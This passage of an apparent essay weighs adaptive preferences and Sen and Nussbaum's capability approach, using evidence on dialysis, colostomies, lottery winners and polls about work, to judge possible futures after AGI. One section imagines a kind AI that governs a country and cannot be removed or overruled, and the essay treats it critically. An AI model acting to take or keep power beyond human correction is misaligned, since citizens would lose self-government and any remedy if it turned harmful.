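| Personal machine | Reality | 140 | 58% |
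| Personal machine, friends and family gone | Reality | 101 | 32% |

Status quo bias can't explain the 90%, because Boris had no single starting point. So most people seem to care about reality, but how often they choose it depends heavily on what they would give up and what they already have. If Lena rejected AI ministers when they were newly introduced but kept them once they were established, we would need to know whether she had imagined losing anything else along with them.

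### Dialysis and colostomies

De Brigard's students knew that they weren't in a machine, but people with chronic illnesses have lived through a change that others can only imagine. They tend to rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

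Either group could be wrong. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, the devices beeped at random every hour or two, and people rated their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Both groups also estimated their moods under various conditions.

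| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own typical week, estimated beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without ever having kidney disease | 1.16 | |

Healthy people thought that dialysis would make them unhappy on average, but the dialysis patients were in a fairly good mood, despite three sessions a week of about three hours each. The difference in recorded mood between the patients and healthy people was small enough to be chance. The patients were also wrong to think they would have been much happier with healthy kidneys, since the people who had healthy kidneys weren't that happy.

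Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, so the most miserable may have stayed out of the study. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to many of the patients who declined, and these patients' average mood was 0.74. That result is reassuring, but it relies on memory and leaves out anyone who had died or given up treatment.

Patients might also say they are happier than they are. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility in public*, describe a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease. Half thought the call came from their clinic and half thought it was a general survey of local residents, but the two groups reported similar life satisfaction. Illness might also change what people mean by a good life. To check this, researchers asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people without, to rate 26 other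 misfortunes, including dandruff and an unpleasant boss. The patients used the scale much as everyone else did, but placed their own illness lower on the list of misfortunes.

So the patients' good moods seem to be real, yet they would still give up a surprising amount of life to be well. Loewenstein and Ubel asked people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, to imagine having ten years to live. The median patient would give up 18 months of that time to have normal bowels for the rest. In an older study, many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

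Perhaps they would give up so much because, like the patients in the mood study, they overestimate how happy good health would make them. But an experiment with members of the public makes me doubt that this fully explains it. People who first thought about how their feelings had faded after past events predicted a better quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg than people who hadn't. Yet they would still give up as many years of life, or run as high a risk of death, to avoid a disability. Loewenstein and Ubel think people care about things that aren't reflected in their mood, including what they are able to do, and I think they are right.

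### People who have been on both sides

Former patients seem like ideal judges of life with a condition, since they have lived both with and without it. *Misremembering colostomies* reports a survey of 95 people with a colostomy, 100 people whose colostomy had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. The former patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did.

Elster's test of sending the farm labourer back to the farm would suggest that current patients' ratings reflect an adaptation that fades once the colostomy is gone. The paper's title suggests instead that former patients have forgotten how tolerable the colostomy was.

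People whose colostomies were reversed may instead be remembering accurately. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues) followed patients for six months from the week after surgery. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted, while those whose colostomies might be reversed did not. Hope of a reversal seems to have kept people from adapting. Those who later had the reversal may have spent the whole time waiting for it, and so had a worse time than the permanent patients. Having lived both before and after a change doesn't make someone a neutral judge of how the earlier life would feel to a person who expected it to last.

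### Lottery winners

The first evidence about good fortune came from a very small study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), in which Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 winners, 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners' average rating of their present happiness was 4.00 and the comparison group's was 3.82, a difference that could easily be chance. The accident victims averaged 2.96, about a point below the winners, though people often retell the study as proof that winning a fortune and being paralysed leave people about equally happy.

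Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini had a far better test in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw, and compared people who had won large sums with similar players who had not. Since the draw decided who won, the groups should otherwise have been alike. Large prizes raised life satisfaction, and the effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. (What winners did about their jobs belongs with the evidence on paid work.)

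The old claim that people return to the same level of happiness whatever happens to them has therefore not held up. Loewenstein and Ubel also accept that adaptation is neither universal nor complete. The finding that healthy people overestimate the misery of illness has much stronger support, as it appears for several conditions and remains after checks on how patients use the scales. Judging by the lottery results, a survey that asked only about happiness would have made the money look less valuable than one that asked about life satisfaction. A survey of life after AGI could easily make free time look less valuable in the same way.

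### Whose rating should count?

Health services have to answer this question because they compare treatments. In the 1978 ratings, the public valued a year on dialysis at 0.39 of a healthy year and patients valued it at 0.56, so ten years on dialysis are worth 3.9 healthy years by the public's ratings and 5.6 by the patients'. Using patients' ratings therefore strengthens the case for keeping them alive but weakens the case for a cure, which would add 4.4 healthy years over a decade rather than 6.1. Loewenstein and Ubel report that British decisions about new drugs relied on the public's ratings.

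The argument for asking patients is that they know what the condition is like, but critics can reply that patients have lowered their expectations, in the way that worries Sen and Nussbaum. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to using that reply against disabled people who say they are content and would not choose to be otherwise. Calling their preference adaptive, in the sense that makes it untrustworthy, assumes that disability is bad for them, but their testimony is evidence about whether it is. The same reasoning would let us dismiss a gay man in an intolerant town who says he is glad to be gay.

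I think Barnes is right that we can't discredit someone's satisfaction with their life just because we would hate to live it, especially when people in our position forecast badly. But it doesn't follow that satisfaction settles the matter. The median colostomy patient was in good spirits and would still give up a year and a half of life to be rid of the colostomy, so taking patients at their word means taking both answers seriously. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither happiness nor choice works alone as a measure of welfare, and that policymakers have to combine them case by case. I find that unsatisfying, but I don't know of a better formula.

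### Contented under a ruler nobody can remove

Suppose an AI has governed a country for three generations. It is kind, and people are healthy, safe and free to complain. But nobody can remove it, overrule it or make it account for its decisions. Before it took power, 75% of citizens opposed AI rule. Now 90% say they are happy, and hardly anyone wants elections back.

If Lena had opposed the change because she pictured a bleak life under machines, these results should change her mind. She would have been making the same mistake as the healthy people who thought dialysis would make them miserable. We should expect many people today to make this mistake about AI futures, because they picture the unfamiliar part and little of the ordinary life that would go on around it. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake, like the patients who overestimated how happy healthy people are.

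The results shouldn't trouble Omar nearly as much, because he never predicted that people would be unhappy. He objected because he thinks people should govern themselves, and a population can be cheerful without doing so. They might also be cheerful for as long as the ruler stays kind, yet have no remedy if the kindness ends. Their mood today would be the same whether the ruler was reliably good or had not yet had a reason to treat them badly.

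Barnes's argument lets the subjects reply that if Omar dismisses their contentment as adaptive because self-government is good for people, he has assumed what he needed to show. He can answer that, unlike a disability, the AI runs the schools and chooses what appears in the news, so it may have shaped the opinions by which its subjects judge it. That gives him a reason to check their testimony, but not to dismiss it. If they had independent schools and histories, had read the best arguments for self-government and still preferred the AI, he would have much weaker grounds for calling their preference adaptive, though he could still say that they were running a serious risk.

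It would help to ask the subjects a version of the colostomy researchers' question, which is how much income they would give up for the power to vote the ruler out. If the typical answer were 15%, they would have a serious loss that their happiness didn't show. If they would give up nothing, the answer would be harder to interpret, because they might have weighed the power and found it worthless, or never thought about having it. To tell which, we would need a standard other than their preferences, such as what they are able to do and be.

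The most useful judgments would come from people who had lived under the AI and then returned to elections, but if nobody can remove the AI, no such people will exist. A country could create such a group by handing over power for ten years, with a guaranteed return to elections. But if people adapt to a government as they do to a colostomy, those who know the arrangement is temporary may never settle into it, and the trial would make life under the AI look worse than it would feel if it were permanent. People might well be happier under a permanent handover partly because they had given up hope of reversing it, and that is a poor reason to make it permanent.

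## Judging AI futures by what people would be able to do and be

People who live contentedly under an AI ruler may have lost something important even if they would give up no income for the power to vote it out. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, points out that a motorcyclist might pay a good deal for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay very little for the right to vote. She still thinks a just society owes people the right to vote but not the right to ride without a helmet. She and Sen judge how well people live by what they are actually able to do and be. On this view, satisfaction and willingness to pay are only evidence of how well people live, and that evidence is sometimes poor.

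### Widows who said they were well

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and Sen later made one comparison from them famous. Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, and no widow chose "indifferent". Yet widows tended to be especially short of food and medical care.

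Sen's explanation is that the widows had quietly accepted their situation, so a utilitarian who added up their complaints would find very little to fix. Nussbaum adds that people used to being looked after may feel unusually discontented when it stops, which could have made the widowers complain more.

The comparison would be more convincing with a doctor's findings on the same people. Widows in rural Bengal were probably younger than widowers, since girls married older men and widows seldom remarried. Some widows may also not have wanted to complain to an official while relatives were listening. Either could explain part of the 43-point gap, but it is hard to believe that only one widow in forty was in poor health a year after a famine.

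Nussbaum found something similar decades later in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, where she talked to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they were much more discontented. They protested to the local government about water, electricity and the lack of a health visitor, and they began to wash more often and keep flies off their food. When she asked what had changed most, they answered, "We are cleaner now." They would not have gone back to living as before.

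A pollster who measured only the women's satisfaction would have concluded that the programme had made things worse. Unlike Elster's fox, the women had never known anything else, which makes them a better model for most people's attitudes to a post-AGI world.

### Happiness, wants and income

Happiness still matters. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, counts it among the things that make a life go well, and objects only to counting nothing else. He imagines someone poor, overworked and ill whom religion or propaganda has made content, and asks whether we can really believe that this person is doing well. Happiness is also a bad guide to what someone values, because people can learn to be happy without something they still value.

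Wants are closer to values, but Sen thinks people usually want a thing because they value it, so "because I want it" is an odd reply to someone who asks why you value it. What people dare to want also depends on what they expect to get. He therefore treats wants as evidence of what a person values, but as weak evidence when we compare confident people with defeated ones. Choices are no easier to interpret, since people choose for the sake of a football team or a great-aunt as well as for themselves. Answers about AI can also reflect concern for others. If someone supports a ban on superintelligence to protect people not yet born, we can't infer from her answer which world would be better for her own life.

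Income would be a poor replacement. Sen compares two poor men, one of whom earns more and eats more but is more undernourished because he has a parasitic disease and a fast metabolism. It would be strange to say that he has the higher standard of living. Food matters for what it lets people do, and the same amount does more for some people than for others.

Sen therefore looks at functionings, the living conditions a person achieves, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. A capability is a person's real ability to achieve a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term "conversion factors" for the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether she can turn what she has into a functioning. For example, a person in a wheelchair needs more resources than other people to get around equally well.

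Two people can have the same functioning but different capabilities. The American Amish believe it is wrong to take part in politics, but Nussbaum notes that they support the right to vote. An Amish man and a woman whose neighbours would beat her for leaving the house may both stay at home on election day, but only the man could have voted. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), which applies Nussbaum's version of the approach to AI, says that people need good resources and must also be able to choose which ones to use, how, and for what purpose. If so, it would not be enough for an AI to give everyone an excellent life that nobody could turn down.

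### With or without a list

Sen has never said which capabilities matter most. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) says that he uses neither a specific list nor a threshold that everyone should reach. She attributes this to his respect for democratic debate, in which he wants people to settle such matters themselves.

Nussbaum thinks this leaves the approach too vague to show whether a society is just. Freedoms conflict, as when a factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to breathe clean air, and some are trivial or bad. When she raised this with Sen in 2001, he replied that freedom is like male strength, which is good in itself even though a man can use it to beat women. That didn't satisfy her, because she thinks an employer's freedom to discriminate by race is unjust by definition, whatever he does with it. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) makes the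 same point using the ability to become a hitman, which nobody would say adds to human flourishing.

Nussbaum's list has ten items: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; other species; play; and control over one's environment. She holds that a society is not fully just unless it brings every citizen up to an adequate level of all ten, so a country can't make up for censorship with better hospitals. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* reads her as allowing additions to the list but no removals.

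The two of them therefore compare societies differently. Sen describes a rule that avoids having to decide how much each thing is worth. Let *x*ᵢ be how much people have of capability *i* in world *x*. Then *x* is better than *y* if

*x*ᵢ ≥ *y*ᵢ for every *i*, and *x*ᵢ > *y*ᵢ for at least one.

If each world is ahead on some capability, Sen's rule does not rank them, and we have to decide which capability matters more. For Nussbaum, each capability has a minimum *t*ᵢ, and a society is just only if its level *x*ᵢ ≥ *t*ᵢ for every *i*. This test can distinguish worlds that Sen's rule can't rank, but it doesn't rank two worlds that both fall below a minimum.

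### Three futures

Imagine three ways that things could go:

- **The company's world.** A company owns machines that produce more than anyone can use. Everyone else gets a large allowance and excellent medicine, and typically lives to 110. Only the company's board has any say in what the machines do.
- **Optional work.** Elected governments control the machines, and people work if they feel like it. They have half the income of people in the company's world, and because voters argue about medical trials, they typically live to 105.
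- **The halt.** Governments stop AI development for good. Most people go on needing a job, and they die of the same illnesses as today, at about 73 on average.

| | Company's world | Optional work | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Best | Nearly as good | Today's illnesses |
| Practical reason | Time to think, but machines may do the planning | Time to think, but machines may do the planning | Little time for people who work long hours |
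| Affiliation | Time for friends, but no equal standing | Time for friends, and equal standing | Much as now |
| Control over one's environment | No vote, and an allowance the board can stop | Real, if voters can overrule the machines | Much as now, including for people without a vote |

Nobody has polled the public on exactly these options, but existing polls suggest how people might answer. Many Americans oppose companies building superintelligent AI, so the company's world would probably rank low. The halt would probably rank high, since most Americans want superhuman AI held back at least until it is safe. But people already living in the company's world might well rank it first.

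On **health**, the halt looks worse than its likely popularity suggests. Most people say they want much longer lives, but someone who supports a halt may not be thinking about the treatments she will go without. A disease that nobody can cure is bad luck, but if a government could get a cure and decides not to, it bears some responsibility for the patients. Nussbaum insists that securing a capability takes active support as well as leaving people alone. A supporter of the halt can reply that it protects everyone from an AI catastrophe, which would be worse for health than any disease, and that medicine can improve without AGI. Both replies are serious, but they have to be weighed against the years of life that people may lose because of the halt.

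The five extra years of life in the company's world show how the two rules differ. Sen's rule can't rank that world against the optional-work world, because the company's world is better on health and the optional-work world is better on political control. Nussbaum's thresholds can rank them if 105 years of life is enough, because the company's world falls below the threshold for political control and the optional-work world may not fall below any threshold.

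**Practical reason** means being able to form a view of what a good life is and to think critically about how to plan one's own. Someone with two jobs and three children has little chance to do this, so the halt doesn't set a high standard. But free time alone may not be enough. Nussbaum follows John Stuart Mill in thinking that mental powers, like muscles, develop only through use. If an AI plans everybody's career, meals and holidays, people remain free to ignore its advice, but after thirty years few may be able to manage without it. The capability could disappear without anyone taking it away, and most people would probably be glad of the help and say so in surveys. The risk is the same in a democracy, so optional work passes this test only if people keep making some decisions for themselves.

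**Affiliation**, in Nussbaum's list, means both living with and caring about other people and having the social conditions for self-respect, including treatment as someone of equal worth. In the company's world, people have plenty of time for friends. But everyone else depends on the board's goodwill, however polite it is, and nobody can hold it to account, so they lack equal standing, though they may not notice or mind.

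A survey could also miss a problem with friendship. Suppose most people came to prefer AI companions, which are never tired or in a bad mood, and freely chose them over human friends. The few who still wanted human friends would have trouble finding any, because one person's capability for friendship depends on other people's choices.

**Control over one's environment** covers politics and property. The company's world fails on politics, and an allowance that the board can stop is not much like property. Income figures would show neither problem. Nussbaum (2012) notes that South Africa under apartheid did very well in development tables although most of its people could not enjoy its wealth. Everyone in the company's world does enjoy the wealth, but a table of incomes still would not show who makes the decisions.

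Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, gives a reason to worry about even a generous board. He describes marriage as a mixture of cooperation and bargaining, in which the partner who would be worse off if it broke down tends to get the worse deal. Whoever does well in one round starts the next with more power, so a small disadvantage can grow. People whose labour nobody needs would have nothing to withhold from the owners of the machines, so they would be in the weaker partner's position. If they lost their say in politics, they could eventually lose their medicine as well. Sen was writing about husbands and wives, who usually care about each other, so the comparison may understate the danger.

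The optional-work future meets the political standard only if voters really have control. Nussbaum doesn't count a right on paper as a capability. If ministers approve whatever the AI recommends because nobody can follow its reasoning, elections won't give people much control. The halt leaves political rights as they are, and many people have none. It would not prevent them from winning the vote or a village from getting clean water, but it would not help with either.

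Optional work is therefore the only one of the three with a good chance of meeting all of Nussbaum's thresholds. It also lets people keep working if they want to, so a capability assessment of it should be much more favourable than the responses leogao got from Americans, who split roughly evenly on a world where magic provided everything. Choosing between the company's world and the halt is much harder, because people would be healthier in the company's world but freer under the halt, and Sen's rule does not rank them. Whether Nussbaum's thresholds can rank them depends on whether the halt fails on health, which depends on what she means by a life of "normal length".

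### How the list depends on the present

"Normal" could mean usual or it could mean a fixed age, and neither reading seems right. If it means usual, the standard rises as medicine improves, and a government can keep it low by preventing medicine from improving. The halt would then meet the standard for length of life because it had stopped that improvement. If "normal" means a fixed age, such as 80, then a woman in the optional-work world who died at 85 for lack of a cheap treatment would have no complaint, although her neighbours could expect another twenty years.

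The same difficulty affects Nussbaum's objection to Elster. She thinks he is too suspicious of people who adjust to reality. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, and she gave up wanting to be the world's best opera singer, and both changes were probably for the best. Giving up on political equality is different because people have a right to it. She argues that telling harmless resignation from the harmful kind therefore requires an account of which goods are central. The philosopher Derek Parfit, however, thought that flying like a bird was well worth wanting.

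Giving up the wish for 150 healthy years has so far been harmless, like giving up the wish to fly, because neither has been possible. If doctors could provide those years, denying them to someone would be more like denying her clean water. Whether resignation is harmful therefore depends on what technology makes possible, and a list from 2003 reflects what was possible then. Someone who used that list to judge the halt could repeat in a theory of justice the adjustment that Nussbaum found in the village.

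The item on control over one's environment includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others. If nobody hired anyone, everyone would equally have no chance of a job, so a society could respect this right without doing anything. It makes more sense to ask what the right is for than whether a society respects it.

Sen argues that earning money outside the home can give a woman more to fall back on, a clearer sense of her own interests, and credit for what she contributes. He cites Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it, and most said their families treated them better. The lace makers of Narsapur, whom Maria Mies studied, worked hard but gained much less. Their lace sold on the world market, but they made it at home, and even they regarded it as a spare-time activity. After AGI, an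 allowance paid to each person, rather than to each household, could give people something to fall back on, but it would not give them credit for contributing.

Sen also suggests how to update the list. He borrows Adam Smith's example of being able to appear in public without shame. The clothes and shoes this requires vary between societies, but the capability stays the same. We could treat employment similarly, as today's means to independence and recognition, and look for other means if jobs disappear. We could also redefine living a life of "normal length" as something like not dying for lack of treatment that one's society could provide.

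Nussbaum would not object in principle to changing her list of capabilities. She has already changed it, expects to do so again, and words it generally so that each country can fill in the details. She also asks whether a theory of justice should itself be aspirational (Nussbaum 2014). But broader wording settles fewer disputes, and the people who reword the list may also be biased toward the conditions they live in.

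Any capabilities we add to Nussbaum's list would also lack a check that she relies on. She doesn't derive the list from what people want, but she counts it in the list's favour that people who have gained these capabilities rarely want to give them up, as with the women who preferred being clean. Nobody has lived after AGI, so we can't yet ask people whether they would give up the capabilities we add.

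### The charge of paternalism

Nussbaum herself asks what right feminists have to march into a place with its own traditions and tell women what they should want. She looks for a position between two extremes, subjective welfarism and platonism. Subjective welfarism gives all existing preferences equal standing, which implies that women who don't ask for clean water don't need it. For a platonist, preferences are irrelevant to what is good, so it doesn't matter that the same women are now happy to have clean water.

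Part of Nussbaum's answer is that governments should provide capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. She also wants to persuade countries to adopt the list, not force them, and would reserve sanctions for grave crimes against humanity. This is a good answer to the charge of bullying but a weaker one to the charge of condescension, since she is still telling contented people that they lack something important. Elizabeth Barnes's argument about disability applies here too, because good health and the use of the senses are both on the list.

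AI could also make paternalism much easier. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. Its approach would combine several theories of the good life, including perfectionist ones, which value traits such as courage and self-mastery. An AI that aimed at capabilities would tell a lonely man about a local choir and leave the decision to him, whereas one that aimed at functionings might keep pestering him until he joined.

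Serene Khader tries to criticize adaptive preferences without insulting the people who have them. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she treats a person's preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it conflicts with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we have reason to think she would change it after examining it and living in better conditions. An outsider can suspect that a preference meets these criteria but needs to talk to the person to find out. Nussbaum describes a woman called Jayamma who never complained that a brick kiln paid women less for heavier work, because she knew nothing would change. On Khader's approach, we would ask whether Jayamma thought the pay was fair or was rationally making the best of bad options.

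Under Khader's conditions, a respondent who dislikes the idea of a world without jobs probably doesn't have an adaptive preference, since plenty of people flourish in paid work. The case of people who are content in the company's world is less clear. Their contentment counts as an adaptive preference only if basic flourishing includes having a political voice, and it may not, because Khader wants an account of flourishing modest enough for people from many cultures to accept.

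Rosa Terlazzo's *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016) sets requirements for the options a person had, not for which one she prefers. On her account, we can criticise the circumstances in which someone came to like an obedient life without claiming that nobody could reasonably choose one. This makes it easier to be even-handed about the future. People in the company's world never had the option of governing themselves, and most people today have never had the option of living comfortably without a job, so we can have doubts about both groups' preferences without calling either way of life bad. But somebody still has to decide which options are good enough, and a list of those might look a lot like Nussbaum's.

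In *What Are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Jessica Begon distinguishes between a preference being a poor guide to what is good for a person and its being a poor guide to what society owes her. This seems the most useful of the three replies here, because it lets us believe people who say they are content and doesn't require us to call anybody irrational. Someone in the company's world may be right that a vote would not make her any happier, but her society may still owe her one. Begon's reply doesn't specify what a society owes people, so it needs to be combined with a theory of justice.

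In *Capabilities for All?* (2017), Begon also proposes treating capabilities as opportunities to control parts of one's life, rather than to function in particular ways. This helps with disability, since a deaf person can control how she communicates without being able to hear. It could also make the list less dependent on the present. Control over how long one lives, as far as medicine allows, doesn't require a view about what length is normal, and someone can control her livelihood with or without an employer.

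A harder case is a population that votes, freely and by a large majority, to hand power permanently to the company. The voters have used their political capability, and an outsider who overruled them would take it away. But the Amish man who stays home on election day can vote next time, and his daughter can vote whatever he decides. The children of the people who voted for the company would have no vote with which to reverse their parents' decision.

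## Paid work: what people say and what happens when they stop

The future where work is optional did best against Nussbaum's list partly because anyone who wants a job can have one. Machines might instead leave very few jobs to choose from, and most Americans seem to dislike that idea. In late 2025 Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 of them to imagine a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. Few welcomed the chance to do whatever interested them instead, Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Even among young people and non-voters, who liked the idea most, fewer than 30% thought it would be a good thing. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people who live without paid work, reports that 67% of respondents in the same poll said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

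Newer polls have similar results. Teslo reports that in Blue Rose's November 2026 poll on visions of an AI utopia, 65% rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. A month earlier, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026) reported that 65% of US adults thought people would lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI made work less meaningful. Among those with jobs, 70% called paid work very or extremely important to their own sense of meaning.

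People's answers seem to depend on whether work disappears or just stops being compulsory. When leogao asked about robots that did only the work nobody wanted to do, 51% thought the world would be better, so some of the opposition in the Blue Rose polls may come from people who want to keep the option of working. The 67% were also talking about what people in general need. Someone can believe that other people would struggle without a job and still be confident that she would find something she enjoyed doing.

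### Jobs or an income

In spring 2026 two nonprofits, the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to choose between two societies in which AI handles most tasks. The "Guaranteed Jobs Society" had shorter hours and better conditions than today, and in the "Guaranteed Income Society" work was no longer central. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that 52% chose jobs, 39% chose income and 9% had no preference. In the same survey, 40% expected their own job to be automated within ten years, but only 21% thought it should be.

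Both societies differ from the present one, so a vote for jobs was not simply a vote for the status quo. Only 26.6% of respondents said their current job met their own definition of a good job. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* concludes that people are defending what jobs at their best should provide, rather than the jobs they have. People who were struggling financially also preferred guaranteed jobs, but those who disliked their own job as well split about evenly. Many respondents mentioned purpose and companionship, and others feared that idle people would turn to drink or crime. Seventy-five percent of participants in Indonesia agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption, compared with only 10% of Buddhist participants.

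The survey recruited people online, and two-thirds of them were under 35, so its results can't be generalised to the world's population. But larger American polls also found majority support for providing jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) asked 6,594 people what the government should prioritise if AI destroys jobs. 54% chose creating new jobs, 17% chose direct income support and 15% wanted neither. In 2017, Pew Research Center asked separately about a guaranteed income and a programme of paid service jobs, and about six in ten Americans backed each.

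| Poll | Format | Support for jobs | Support for an income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US | Two separate questions | 58% | 60% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 64 countries | Choice between two societies | 52% | 39% |
| Blue Rose Research, US | Choice of government priority | 54% | 17% |

Support for jobs hardly varies, whereas support for an income ranges from 17% to 60%. The polls differ in date, country and detail, but much of the variation probably comes from whether respondents could back both policies or had to pick one. At least 18% of Pew's respondents backed both, since the two figures add up to 118%. If they could pick only one, most of them might pick jobs, but that wouldn't show that they object to the income.

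The options in the Blue Rose question were also unequal, because it set "good-paying jobs" against money for "basic needs". The think tank ITIF calls the whole report a Democratic Party messaging document in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). The report's last slide does rank messages by how much they help Democrats, which gives the pollster a motive for wording that favours jobs, but Blue Rose printed the question in full, so anyone can see the imbalance. Support for a jobs guarantee also varies with who is taxed to fund it. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) found 65% in favour when the tax fell on incomes above $200,000 and 75% when it fell on incomes above $1 million.

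### What people do with a windfall

In a study published in 1955, Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss asked 401 employed American men whether they would keep working if they inherited enough to live comfortably without working, and 80% said they would. Researchers still use the question.

Lottery winners provide a rough check on such answers. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, between 85% and 89% of winners kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was a little under $400,000 in today's money, or about $13,000 a year over thirty years, so many of those winners could not have retired early in comfort. But the average prize in one of the American studies was $7.2 million, and winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. A few enormous prizes could have raised that second average a lot, so the typical winner who kept working may not have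 been a multimillionaire.

Winners who keep their jobs may also work less. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours. David Cesarini and three colleagues measured the overall effect in 2017 by comparing Swedish lottery players who had won different amounts. Winners' earnings fell modestly right away and stayed lower, with similar drops for men and women. Chan and colleagues report that winners spend about 11% of their unearned income on working less over their lifetimes, so someone who wins $100,000 would give up roughly $11,000 in earnings.

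The lottery results are good evidence that money alone does not make most people stop working, but much weaker evidence about a society where nobody needs a job. A lottery winner who quits will find that her friends are still at work and that people still ask her what she does. Her job still exists, and somebody wants her to do it. If everyone had won and a machine could do the job better, she might stop for reasons that no lottery study could reveal.

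Cash trials have the same limitation and some others. OpenResearch, an American nonprofit, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group $50 a month. In 2024 its researchers reported that the larger payments reduced employment by about 2 percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. But few people can live on $1,000 a month, and anyone who quit would have needed a job again when the money ran out. A permanent income large enough to live on could have a much bigger effect. Chan and colleagues leave basic income trials out of their review, mainly because participants generally still needed to work.

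*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that most workers would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. This seems to contradict the lottery studies, but lottery winners who keep working have both the prize and their wages, whereas Jacobs asked what income people would accept in exchange for leaving. People can also leave a job without giving up work. A warehouse worker who took the offer might open a bakery, and would count as still working in the lottery studies.

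One in five workers would stay in their job even if offered 120% of their salary to leave, so they would give up at least a fifth of their pay to keep it. The share was similar among low earners (21%) and high earners (22%), and only slightly smaller among blue-collar workers (17%) than among white-collar workers (21%).

People who do need their wages tend to think of money first. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) reports a British survey from April 2026 in which more people preferred to take AI's productivity gains as higher pay than as shorter hours. They might well choose differently once they had enough money, so this is weak evidence of how they would value free time after AGI.

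### Why losing a job hurts

The textile factory in Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed around 1930, and most families lost their wages. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied how the villagers used their free time and found that they did less than before. Loans from the village library fell by about half, even though it had stopped charging for them. Men dawdled in the street, while women, who still had households to run, walked faster.

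Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in some collective purpose. She thought losing these was the main reason unemployment is so distressing. The psychologist David Fryer thought the main reason was poverty, which leaves people unable to plan or do much of what they want. Brookings' *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) points out that any choice between a basic income and guaranteed jobs depends heavily on assumptions about why unemployment is distressing. If Fryer is right, a generous income might be enough without guaranteed jobs.

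Marienthal can't settle the dispute, because its people lost their wages and their routines at the same time. Chan and colleagues describe a study of unemployed Australians that tested both theories. Financial strain was the best predictor of how people felt. Status, time structure and collective purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. The study covered only one point in time, so low spirits could have disrupted people's routines rather than the other way round.

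The result for social contact is surprising, since companionship is one of the reasons people give for wanting guaranteed jobs. European studies likewise find that unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends and family. They give up clubs and expensive outings, largely because they are short of money. People may still miss their colleagues, which a count of social visits would not show.

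Income support doesn't remove all the harm. In Denmark, which has a strong welfare state, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79% higher death rate that year and an 11% higher rate twenty years later. Day-to-day mood suffers much less. Some research finds that employed and unemployed people feel about equally good over an average day, because the unemployed spend more of it on leisure and less on work they don't enjoy. The unemployed are still much less satisfied with their lives.

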